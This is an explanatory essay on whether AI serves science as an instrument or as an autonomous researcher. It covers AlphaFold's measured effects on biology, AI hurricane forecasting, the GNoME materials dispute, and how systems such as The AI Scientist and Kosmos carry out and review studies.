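# AI in Science: Instrument for Human Scientists or Autonomous Researcher?

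## What are the two pictures of AI's role in science?

Artificial intelligence (AI) entered scientific research in the 1960s, when a team at Stanford University built DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the history from DENDRAL to Adam, a robotic system that his group built to study yeast genes. Adam picked experiments that could separate competing hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis. Adam was unusual. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, recounts that AI in science largely meant specialised programs for narrow jobs such as classification and prediction until the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

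Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code, widened the range of scientific tasks AI could do. A model on its own answers a request and stops. An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes many steps towards a goal, using software, databases or laboratory equipment. It splits the goal into subtasks, picks a tool for each, inspects the output and changes its plan when something fails. Developers often have several agents work together, with one searching the literature, another writing code and a third criticising the result.

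The instrument view holds that AI will change science mainly as a tool, with human scientists deciding how to use it, what to aim for and how to interpret the results. The autonomy view holds that AI agents will run whole research programmes, including choosing the questions. A research programme here means a series of linked studies in which each result determines what comes next. The dispute is about more than labour, because a machine that did all the pipetting and statistics for a person who decided what to look at next would still fit the instrument view.

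### The stages of research

Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, divide research into six stages, from selecting a problem to communicating the results. Seven stages work better for tracking AI's role: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, executing it, analysing the results, writing them up and reviewing the work. AI now does some of the work at every stage, but the quality is very uneven.

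The first stage is the most contested. Language models readily propose credible-sounding questions, but Al-Hashimi and Jennings, both senior leaders of British universities, find that models struggle to establish whether a question is open, valuable or worth sustained work. Some developers try to design agents that overcome this. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gives an agent written instructions to start from recent technologies, look for problems in other fields, discard candidates with known faults and get a critique from a different model.

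Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to generate, debate and rank hypotheses in biomedicine. Ranking is often what laboratories need most. Jonah Cool, who heads life-sciences partnerships at the AI company Anthropic, told Goldman (2026, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*) that the typical request comes from a scientist who wants to do 100 experiments but has money for ten.

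Design has a mathematical recipe, which King sets out. For each possible experiment *d*, a model estimates the probability of every result *y* that the experiment might give, and a utility function *U*(*d*, *y*) states how much each result would be worth. The system picks the experiment *d*\* with the highest expected utility:

*d*\* = argmax over *d* of E[*U*(*d*, *y*)]

Utility can mean a better chemical yield, less uncertainty, or a result that clearly separates two rival hypotheses. The formula can be used to select an experiment only after someone has defined *U*, which people usually do in advance in present systems.

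How an AI agent carries out an experiment depends on the field. If the experiment is a computation, the agent can write the code, submit the job and collect the output. Mistakes are more serious in a wet lab, where people or robots handle physical samples such as cells, proteins or chemicals. King observes that while a false sentence is undesirable, a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard.

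Some users report that AI saves them a lot of time on analysis and writing. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) quotes an epidemiologist whose analyses of inherited brain-tumour risk now take about a tenth of the time, and whose group checked the results independently. It also describes the neuroscientist Jérôme Lecoq, whose agents read thousands of papers and draft long review articles. One such review could take his team two years, and he now has about ten. Anthropic picked these customers for a product launch, so their results show what is possible but are poor evidence of what is typical.

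Agents also review papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that writes a paper and then peer-reviews it. King thinks machine-generated claims need experimental testing or formal proof, and that a second language model's approval is not enough.

### The instrument view

In *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, Noble (2026), a biomedical engineer at Oxford who chaired the Royal Society's working group on AI in science, separates the doing of science from the thinking. AI tools may assist with the doing, she writes, but the thinking "needs to remain the responsibility of the human". One reason is that researchers more easily accept a wrong answer when nobody can inspect how the model works, especially if the answer matches their own hypothesis, so somebody has to be able to challenge the output. She also worries that scientists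 who hand over their reasoning will lose the habit of it. She cites a study that found a negative correlation between frequent AI use and critical thinking, though this cannot establish whether the tools caused the difference.

Noble knows of systems that automate entire discovery processes, but she expects scientists "for the foreseeable future" to see more narrow assistants, each fitted to the needs and data of one field. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, as reported by Manyika (2026) in *Introductory Notes*, expects a bigger change in the scientist's job, from solver of puzzles to "architect of questions", but this too leaves the questions to people.

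Al-Hashimi and Jennings base their case on responsibility. They allow that full automation may work in narrow cases, but call it "neither realistic nor desirable as a general model". The first claim is a prediction that gets harder to defend with each more capable AI model, while the second doesn't depend on the first and is easier to defend. Al-Hashimi and Jennings anticipate the objection that statements about what AI cannot do soon become outdated. They reply that more powerful systems only increase the need for human responsibility, because a program cannot answer for the consequences of its work. Progress in AI alone will not refute that argument, but it is weaker than it looks, because a person can answer for a research programme without having chosen its questions, as the director of any large institute does.

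Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, reaches a similar conclusion for safety reasons. He argues that giving AI goals to pursue in the world is risky, even in science, until researchers can make sure those goals match human ones. Manyika describes Bengio's alternative, "Scientist AI", as a system that would build explanatory theories and answer questions without acting on the world.

### The autonomy view

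On 30 June 2026 Zubair Jandali, who heads the commercial side of Anthropic's healthcare and life-sciences business, said of the company's language model that "Claude can run the work, not help with it, not accelerate it" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). He compared science to programming, where engineers have moved from asking a model for one piece of code at a time to building loops that keep an agent working until it meets a set condition. He said the scientific method is also a loop, in which scientists run an experiment, analyse the data and ask the next question. In his account the loop stalls at the analysis, which is done at a keyboard. The analogy leaves out laboratory work such as growing cells, which faster analysis does not speed up.

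Anthropic has made more modest claims elsewhere. Its launch page for Claude Science, released the same day, describes the product as a "workbench for scientists" that asks before it reaches new computing resources and lets the user revoke its decisions. At the event, chief executive Dario Amodei was optimistic about AI as a general scientific collaborator but said "We don't know for sure". In January the company's life-sciences lead had advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the US drug regulator on its own. Anthropic has therefore voiced both views within half a year, and "run the work" is best read as the most ambitious version of its position.

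Some builders of "AI scientists" go further. Developers use the term for agent systems meant to carry research from idea to written result, whether or not such systems are really scientists. Clune presents The AI Scientist as the strongest demonstration to date of automating the whole research process. Pfister (2026) calls ScientistTwo "not merely an assistive tool but an autonomous scientific pioneer", though it starts from a problem that a human expert supplies. The philosopher Jedlička thinks the human role in such settings can shrink to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. A defender of the instrument view could accept that description, because the objective still comes from a person.

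King argues that every component of science has already been automated somewhere, and that the remaining problem is to join the components together. Machines can keep many hypotheses open, while people usually consider only one or a few. Human partners may also stop being useful. In chess, people could add strategic judgement while programs were imperfect, but the same contribution may become neutral or harmful once a program is strong enough.

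King supports this with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped more when the humans alone outperformed the AI alone. This is a case for handing over each stage once AI does it better than people, but not for handing over everything now. King lists choosing important questions and recognising a wrongly framed problem among the things people still do better.

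### A scale of autonomy

Most real arrangements lie somewhere between the two pictures. The level of autonomy of a piece of research is how many of its decisions the AI makes, and four steps cover the range:

1. AI does one task. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence, and biologists decide which proteins matter and what the prediction means.
2. AI does a whole stage. Co-Scientist produces and ranks hypotheses, and scientists decide which of them to test.
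3. AI runs a closed loop on a question people set. In a closed loop the results of an experiment go back to the AI, which then chooses the next experiment; A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made inorganic compounds in this way for 17 days.
4. AI chooses the questions. The usual candidate is Kosmos, from the research organisation FutureHouse, which a 2026 machine-learning workshop, ICML's *AI for Science*, credits with pursuing questions "without human guidance".

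Whether any system has reached the top step depends on what counts as choosing. Fujimura's arguably has. In five runs on a laptop, all of which Fujimura reports, the agent went from formulating a question to a revised paper with no research input from people. But one or two sentences set the research area beforehand. Over 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the topics of the candidate questions, and Fujimura settled on the area after seeing this. AI systems also reviewed the papers, and judged them to be at or near the level of a conference workshop. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that a closed-loop laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden can identify biological questions for itself, within research on brewer's yeast.

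On King's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, these few early cases reach level 4, where a system formulates subsidiary questions inside a broad domain that people define. At level 5, a system would identify important problems without such a boundary and create new concepts and methods for attacking them. No system has reached level 5, and King, who is an enthusiast, writes that none matches the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

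Other scales use similar numbers for different things. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, gives its highest grade, L4, to systems whose results shape their next step, including The AI Scientist. That grade corresponds roughly to step three here. The ICML workshop places the same system near the far end of a range from "tool" through "co-author" to "founder", while *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, treats AI-led autonomy as a future goal. A claim of "full autonomy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which decisions it covers.

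### Decisions, importance and credit

Arguments about AI in science often confuse who made the decisions with how important the result is and who gets the credit. King would determine who made the decisions from a log of what people did, showing who selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, resolved the failures and interpreted the result. An expert who quietly repairs a machine's reasoning greatly reduces its autonomy, while someone who replaces a reagent bottle does not reduce it at all.

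A result's importance has little to do with how autonomous the AI was, so a prize-winning result is poor evidence about whether a human or the AI was in charge. AlphaFold is on the lowest step of the autonomy scale, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Fujimura's agent is near the top, and its papers reached about workshop level.

Institutions set the rules for credit. Most publishers and professional societies with authorship policies for AI bar AI systems from being authors, according to *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifiers for AI authors. The usual reason, which Al-Hashimi and Jennings endorse, is that authorship carries responsibility. A list of human authors therefore does not establish that humans made the decisions. King would keep human guarantors for every paper but give an AI system a citable identity in the record of contributions. The ICML workshop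 mixes credit with decision-making when it uses "co-author", a term of credit, for a degree of decision-making by systems that most journals would refuse to list.

### Where both views can hold

Each view can be right in different fields. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking an answer takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. For biomedicine, she describes an arrangement between the two views, in which AI continuously reviews hypotheses against accumulating results and records which hypothesis led to which experiment, while scientists choose the experiments.

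The two pictures can also both be right, at different times. King calls the current strengths of human scientists tendencies, not permanent boundaries. He and Noble are closer on the near term than their rhetoric suggests, since King also expects the most capable systems to combine human and machine intelligence "for the foreseeable future". Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, announce a new paradigm of AI-driven research but still keep people central to framing problems, judging results and answering for them. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after the near term, and whether people should allow it.

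The success of AI instruments does not count against AI agents either, because an agent may use instruments of its own. The agents in Claude Science can use specialised models such as OpenFold3, which predicts molecular structures, much as a biologist would use AlphaFold. The scientist who set the agents their task may in turn be using them as an instrument. Which view fits such a case depends on whether a person or an AI decided what to study next after the first results came in.

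## What has AI achieved as an instrument in scientists' hands?

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is the best-documented case of AI as a scientific instrument. More than 3.3 million scientists have used its predictions, according to Manyika, and economists have had five years to measure what changed.

### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but they need an experiment to find the shape. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and infer the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein (2026) explain in *How Artificial Intelligence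 Shapes Science* that one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have published about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, while databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences.

The protein-folding problem is to predict a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence alone. Trying every possible shape would take too long. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, a full search would take 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

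In 1994 computational biologists set up a blind test, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, groups predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet released. The main score, out of 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to their true positions. CASP's assessors treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 through 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

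*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error in predicting a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

### What goes in and what comes out

The user supplies a protein's amino-acid sequence. AlphaFold also needs related sequences from other organisms, aligned position by position. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they tend to change together as the protein evolves, so positions that vary together across the sequences are likely to be close together in the structure. AlphaFold can also use known structures of similar proteins, but it does nearly as well without them.

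Inside the program are two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of amino acids in the protein. A stack of 48 neural-network blocks updates each table using the other. Many of the updates to the pair table work on three amino acids at a time, because distances between three points *i*, *j* and *k* must obey the triangle inequality:

*d*(*i*, *k*) ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*) + *d*(*j*, *k*)

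A table that breaks this rule cannot describe a real object. A final module starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one into place. The network then runs again on its own output to refine the result. It produces a position for every atom except hydrogen. Google DeepMind (2021) reported that, with the related sequences already assembled, a protein of 400 amino acids took just over a minute on one graphics processor.

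The network learned all this from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters deposit their structures. The developers then used it to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the archive's structures.

Most biologists never need to run AlphaFold themselves, because the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted protein structures. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, maintains the database with Google DeepMind.

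### How biologists use the confidence scores

AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a prediction a score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the structure is around it. EMBL-EBI labels scores above 90 "very high" and scores below 50 "very low". AlphaFold may also predict two parts of a protein well but be unable to place them relative to each other. EMBL-EBI's training page *PAE* explains a separate score for this, the expected error in the distance between any two amino acids.

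Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, checked the pLDDT against structures from crystallography:

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share wrong by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

Errors rise steadily as the score falls, so the score works, but a tenth of the amino acids in the best class are still badly placed. For comparison, two crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms typically differ by 0.3 ångströms. Terwilliger and colleagues also looked at side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and are often involved in the protein's chemical reactions. In regions of moderate to high confidence, at least 7% of side chains clearly contradicted the experimental data.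 The rate was the same for amino acids that the original papers had singled out, so these errors are just as common in the places biologists care about.

An error of one ångström makes little difference when comparing distant evolutionary relatives, whose structures may differ by two or three, but it can matter a great deal when fitting a drug molecule into a protein's pocket, especially as AlphaFold2 doesn't account for other molecules bound to the protein. Terwilliger and colleagues advise treating a prediction as a very useful hypothesis and confirming the details by experiment. Low confidence scores are also useful, because many of the regions that get them probably have no fixed shape.

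### Which decisions people made

People defined the problem half a century before AlphaFold, built the archive it learned from and designed the test that showed it worked. They also choose which proteins to study and interpret the results. Hill and Stein give the example of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who had spent years studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory had found that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential for fertilisation, but did not know how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. Pauli's team then hypothesised that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and further experiments by the team supported the idea.

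The view of AI as an instrument is most convincing in this case, because AlphaFold's contribution was indispensable, or nearly so, but would have meant nothing to someone who did not know about Bouncer.

This view also fits the one clear Nobel precedent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024) announced that half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to David Baker for designing proteins by computer, and the other half jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind "for protein structure prediction". Hassabis and Jumper won for building the instrument and using it to solve an old problem.

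### What AlphaFold changed in biology

Google DeepMind released the first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million by July 2022. Few biologists had expected predictions this good, so Hill and Stein could treat the release as a natural experiment, with good records from before and after a sudden outside change.

They first studied experimenters, whose work AlphaFold seemed most likely to replace. Among 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, they found almost no change in the rate of deposits. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. The leading journals also kept publishing such structures at about the same rate. Deposits might have grown without AlphaFold, so a steady rate does not prove that AlphaFold replaced no experiments, but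 it does rule out a collapse.

Structural biologists still have reasons to do expensive experiments. Terwilliger and colleagues found errors in AlphaFold's predictions. An experimenter can also study a protein in a particular situation, such as bound to a drug or in acidic surroundings, while AlphaFold usually gives its default shape. Hill and Stein consider the possibility that structural biologists simply prefer the work they trained for, but this seems a weaker explanation than the errors.

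AlphaFold has changed how crystallographers determine protein structures. To turn an X-ray pattern into a structure, they mostly use molecular replacement, a method that needs a similar structure as a starting guess. Before 2021, proteins unlike any already solved had no such guess, and their structures were about 40 percentage points less likely to come from this method than those of proteins with a solved relative. By early 2024, the gap had fallen below ten points. Among molecular replacement structures with no solved relative and a reported starting model, more than half began from an AlphaFold prediction.

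For the wider effect on biology, Hill and Stein compared two groups within a curated set of 546,646 proteins. About 8% already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold arrived. A prediction added little to what biologists knew about these, so they served as the comparison group. The others gained a structure for the first time. The outcome was the number of papers about each protein, leaving out papers that report structures. The solved proteins had started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of absolute numbers. With *P* as the average number of papers per protein, the effect is:

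effect = (*P* unsolved, after ÷ *P* unsolved, before) ÷ (*P* solved, after ÷ *P* solved, before) − 1

Research on the two groups of proteins had been growing at similar rates before the release. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins, and the gap reached 35 to 40% by 2024. Hill and Stein summarise the range as 15 to 40%. Papers on the unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which makes it less likely that something else in 2021 caused the shift. If proteins with a fairly close solved relative also count as solved, the effect shrinks to between 7 and 17%.

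These percentages measure how biologists shifted their attention and don't show whether biology as a whole produced more. They also start from a low base, and a typical unsolved protein still gets far less research than a typical solved one.

Hill and Stein found no significant increase in early-stage drug development for the newly predicted proteins, which they measured by counting laboratory tests of whether candidate drug molecules act on a given protein. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies never publish many of their tests, so they could have missed a modest increase. If there was no increase, a plausible reason is that before anyone looks for a drug, biologists have to establish what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals. Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*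 that even very capable structure prediction is "only one piece of a very large puzzle".

An instrument of this kind makes one input to research easy to produce. Researchers who used to produce that input by hand use the instrument to take on harder cases, and those who needed the input take up questions they had avoided. A later step in the research then becomes the bottleneck.

### When an instrument broadens research

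*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. The share of structural biology projects aimed at novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicts with high confidence.

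That is surprising for a system that learns from past research, and studies of AI in science more generally have warned of a narrowing of topics. Sun and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let *z* be how far a project lies from existing knowledge, and *h*(*z*) the chance of success that a researcher sees in it. The gain from a tool is then:

*r*(*z*) = *h* with the tool(*z*) ÷ *h* without it(*z*)

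Whether AI narrows or broadens a field depends on where the particular tool helps most. A tool that helps most with familiar problems draws researchers back to them, while one that helps most with unfamiliar problems draws them into new areas. Molecular replacement on its own favours familiar proteins, since it needs the solved structure of a related protein. AlphaFold helps most with unfamiliar proteins, and by supplying starting guesses for them it also removed much of the older method's bias.

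### Weather forecasting

Forecasters use AI predictions every day and can soon check them against the weather. Conventional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from records of past weather. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. In October 2026, the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana.

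The model's results for the season are also good, and they are better evidence than one storm. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to early September the model had beaten every other publicly available model at predicting the tracks of Atlantic and Pacific storms. For the second year running, it also beat the Center's own forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. At predicting storm strength, it has only matched the official forecast, and a method that blends several models has done best. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were less accurate than simple historical averages. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026, but so far it applies only to single forecasts, not to the sets of parallel runs that forecasters prefer.

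The Center's forecasters see the AI output before they publish, yet their final track forecasts are still less accurate than the AI model alone. This looks like the pattern King described in chess, where human additions eventually do harm, but the forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency, as Lowry explains. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, and officials cannot order, cancel and reorder an evacuation at that pace.

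### The dispute over new materials

AI's success in materials science is much less settled. In November 2023 Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising candidates for synthesis. Experimenters had independently made 736 of the structures. DeepMind determined stability by calculation, counting a crystal as stable if it had lower energy than any combination of competing compounds.

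The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were slight variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" before anyone had shown a use for it. Another group of chemists concluded that year that A-Lab, the robotic laboratory, had made no new materials, partly because some of its products were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly ordered than in the computer model.

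Even if both critiques are right, the calculations can still be useful, because a long list of probably stable crystals can save a chemist time, much as a predicted protein structure does. The problem was counting entries on the list as discoveries. Manyika, who is enthusiastic about AI in science, acknowledges that the field's announcements have included simulated breakthroughs that did not match reality.

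### The conditions for a good instrument

AlphaFold and the hurricane models had a fixed task, plenty of data and a clear score. DeepMind chose protein folding partly because it had such a score. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, CASP co-founder John Moult says the company wanted a problem where it could tell "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded, so he was not surprised by the news in summer 2026 that it had dissolved the team. Much of structural biology remains unsolved, including how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them. Work on binding continues at Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, which reported in February 2026 that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of binding prediction.

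Like CASP, GNoME had a fixed task, plenty of data and a clear score. But its score measured stability, while chemists wanted novelty and usefulness, which nobody could compute. CASP scored predictions against experimentally determined protein structures, which were what biologists wanted to know.

The users also differed in whether they started with a specific question. Pauli had a question about fertilisation and needed one missing piece of the answer, and a hurricane forecaster needs to know where a particular storm will be on a given day. GNoME gave chemists hundreds of thousands of predicted materials before they had asked a question, and they then had to work out which ones were useful.

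## How does an AI scientist carry out a study on a computer?

An AI scientist has to get from a broad topic to a finished paper, whereas AlphaFold gives missing information to a scientist who already has a question. Developers of an AI scientist must therefore turn every stage of research into a task for language models. The best-documented example is The AI Scientist, which a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia described in *Nature* in March 2026. Sakana AI says the work took a year and a half. The system does research on machine learning, where an experiment is usually a program that trains a model and measures how well it performs, so the whole study can be done on a computer.

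### From a topic to a set of experiments

A user names a subfield of machine learning, and a language model proposes ideas for studies in it. For each idea, the model writes a hypothesis, a plan of experiments and the likely risks. Its input includes its earlier proposals, which should make new ideas differ from them. It also searches a database of papers so that it can drop any idea too close to published work. Clune and his colleagues found that separate runs still often produce very similar ideas.

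The first version of the system could only modify a working program that people had written for each topic. It carried out up to five experiments in a fixed order, tried up to four times to repair one that crashed, and produced papers for about $10 to $15 each. The second version writes its program from scratch. First attempts often fail, so it uses tree search, a method that keeps many partial solutions and extends the most promising ones. Each node in the tree is one attempt at an experiment, with its plan, program, results and charts. The tree grows as follows:

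1. The system picks an existing node, either a failed one to repair or a working one to improve.
2. A language model writes a new plan and program, and the system runs the program for up to an hour.
3. If the program crashes, the new node counts as failed.
4. If the program runs, the system draws charts of the results, and a model that can read images inspects them. A node with misleading or unlabelled charts also counts as failed.
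5. A language model compares the working nodes by their results and charts, and the search continues from the best.

The system does this in four stages. It first gets a simple version of the experiment to run, then tunes settings such as the learning rate, then carries out the main experiments. Finally, it runs ablations, removing one component of the method at a time to see which ones matter. The best node of each stage becomes the starting point of the next. For the papers that the team sent to human reviewers, the stages were limited to 21, 12, 12 and 12 nodes. One paper takes from several hours to 15 hours.

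### Writing and reviewing the paper

A language model then fills in an empty conference template from the notes and charts. It searches the literature in up to 20 rounds and has to justify each citation, while the image-reading model compares figures with their captions. The papers can still contain errors. In one paper by the first version, an error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093, and the system reported this as a 3.3% improvement. The same paper named the wrong graphics processor, because the system had no record of the hardware and guessed.

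The last step is the Automated Reviewer. A language model writes five separate reviews of the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and then acts as the chair who weighs them and decides. The team tested it on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, whose decisions are public. Conferences reject most papers, so a reviewer that always said no would have a decent score on plain accuracy. The team therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of paper equal weight:

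balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects)

For a human benchmark, the team used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

| Who judged the papers | Accepted papers it also accepts | Rejected papers it also rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
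| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because the model cannot have seen those decisions in training. On them, the Automated Reviewer matches the human committee's balanced accuracy, but it accepted half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while people rejected half of the papers that other people had accepted. Leniency is the wrong bias for a machine that has to filter another machine's output, though it depends partly on the instructions. When the team told the model to reject papers when in doubt, it wrongly accepted only 18% of rejected papers instead of 45%, but it also turned down 41% of the good ones.

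The comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers. Also, the accepted ICLR papers were final versions while the rejected ones were original submissions, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

Clune and his colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to find out what makes the papers better. Scores rose as they increased the search budget from 4 to 32 nodes and as they moved to newer language models, from GPT-4 to the models of mid-2025. A model's release date explained about half of the variation in scores, and papers by the latest models came close to the standard of a conference workshop. A reviewer that rewards polished writing might create this trend, since newer models also write better, but one that is equally lenient with every paper would not.

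### The workshop test

Human reviewers gave a more independent verdict. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop on ideas in deep learning that had not worked. Workshops are side meetings of a conference for early or exploratory work, and this one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI but not which.

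Two of the papers scored below the average threshold for acceptance. The third received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, having decided beforehand to withdraw every AI-written submission to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had agreed on how to disclose and judge such work.

The paper tested a way of training neural networks to combine familiar elements in new ways, and reported that the method did not help. When the developers checked the program behind it, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes the measured accuracy unreliable. The paper also credited the wrong people with inventing the type of network it used, and was unclear about which part of the network the method acted on. The reviewer who gave it a 7 misunderstood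 this last point when summarising the method. Passing peer review at a workshop is therefore better evidence that the paper read like a reasonable contribution than that the experiment was sound.

People also chose which ideas to pursue and which papers to submit. They took two of the system's 25 ideas in core machine learning and one of its 136 ideas for practical applications, then submitted three of the 37 write-ups that followed. Clune and his colleagues point out that the three papers would have existed without this selection, among many others and at a higher total cost, but somebody would still have had to find them. The success rate of one in three applies to papers that experts had already chosen, and knowing which results deserve attention is a large part of a scientist's skill.

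The three papers used models from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about what the same pipeline would produce with a model from late 2026.

### How Kosmos keeps hundreds of agents on one subject

The AI Scientist runs its own experiments. Kosmos, developed by FutureHouse and the company Edison Scientific, looks for discoveries in data that scientists have already collected. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that earlier agents lost track of their work after a limited number of actions. To prevent this, Kosmos keeps a shared record, which its developers call a structured world model.

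A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten tasks in parallel, some for agents that analyse the data and some for agents that read the literature. Summaries of their results go into the shared record, which Kosmos uses to set the next cycle's tasks. An agent that starts late in the run can build on earlier findings without reading everything the others did. A run lasts up to 12 hours and on average involves about 200 agent tasks, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

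To measure accuracy, the developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked outside scientists to check them without seeing Kosmos's own code or sources. The scientists found 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. These percentages imply just 19 interpretations, 11 of them accurate, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 77%. Still, the gap fits other observations by Mitchener and colleagues that Kosmos often made claims that were too strong and often treated statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

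One of its successes has the same flaw. Kosmos received measurements from the brains of cooled mice and concluded, like the researchers who had collected the data, that cooling makes the brain recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also ruled out that the brain was making new ones. The data could not support the second conclusion, because they recorded amounts at a single moment, not how fast the brain was producing anything.

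Two of the headline figures for Kosmos need careful interpretation. Research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that the work in a long run would have taken them 6.1 months on average, while the developers calculated 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. Both estimates assume that a person would do all the same tasks, but a good scientist would skip most of the 1,500 papers. The other figure is the number of discoveries. The developers present seven, of which three reproduce findings that Kosmos had not accessed and four add something new. In one of the four, Kosmos proposed that certain neurons are vulnerable in ageing because they lose the proteins that keep an "eat me" signal hidden from the brain's immune cells. The developers found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a similar one in human tissue.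 All of this evidence is gene activity in existing datasets, so it makes the mechanism more plausible but does not test it directly.

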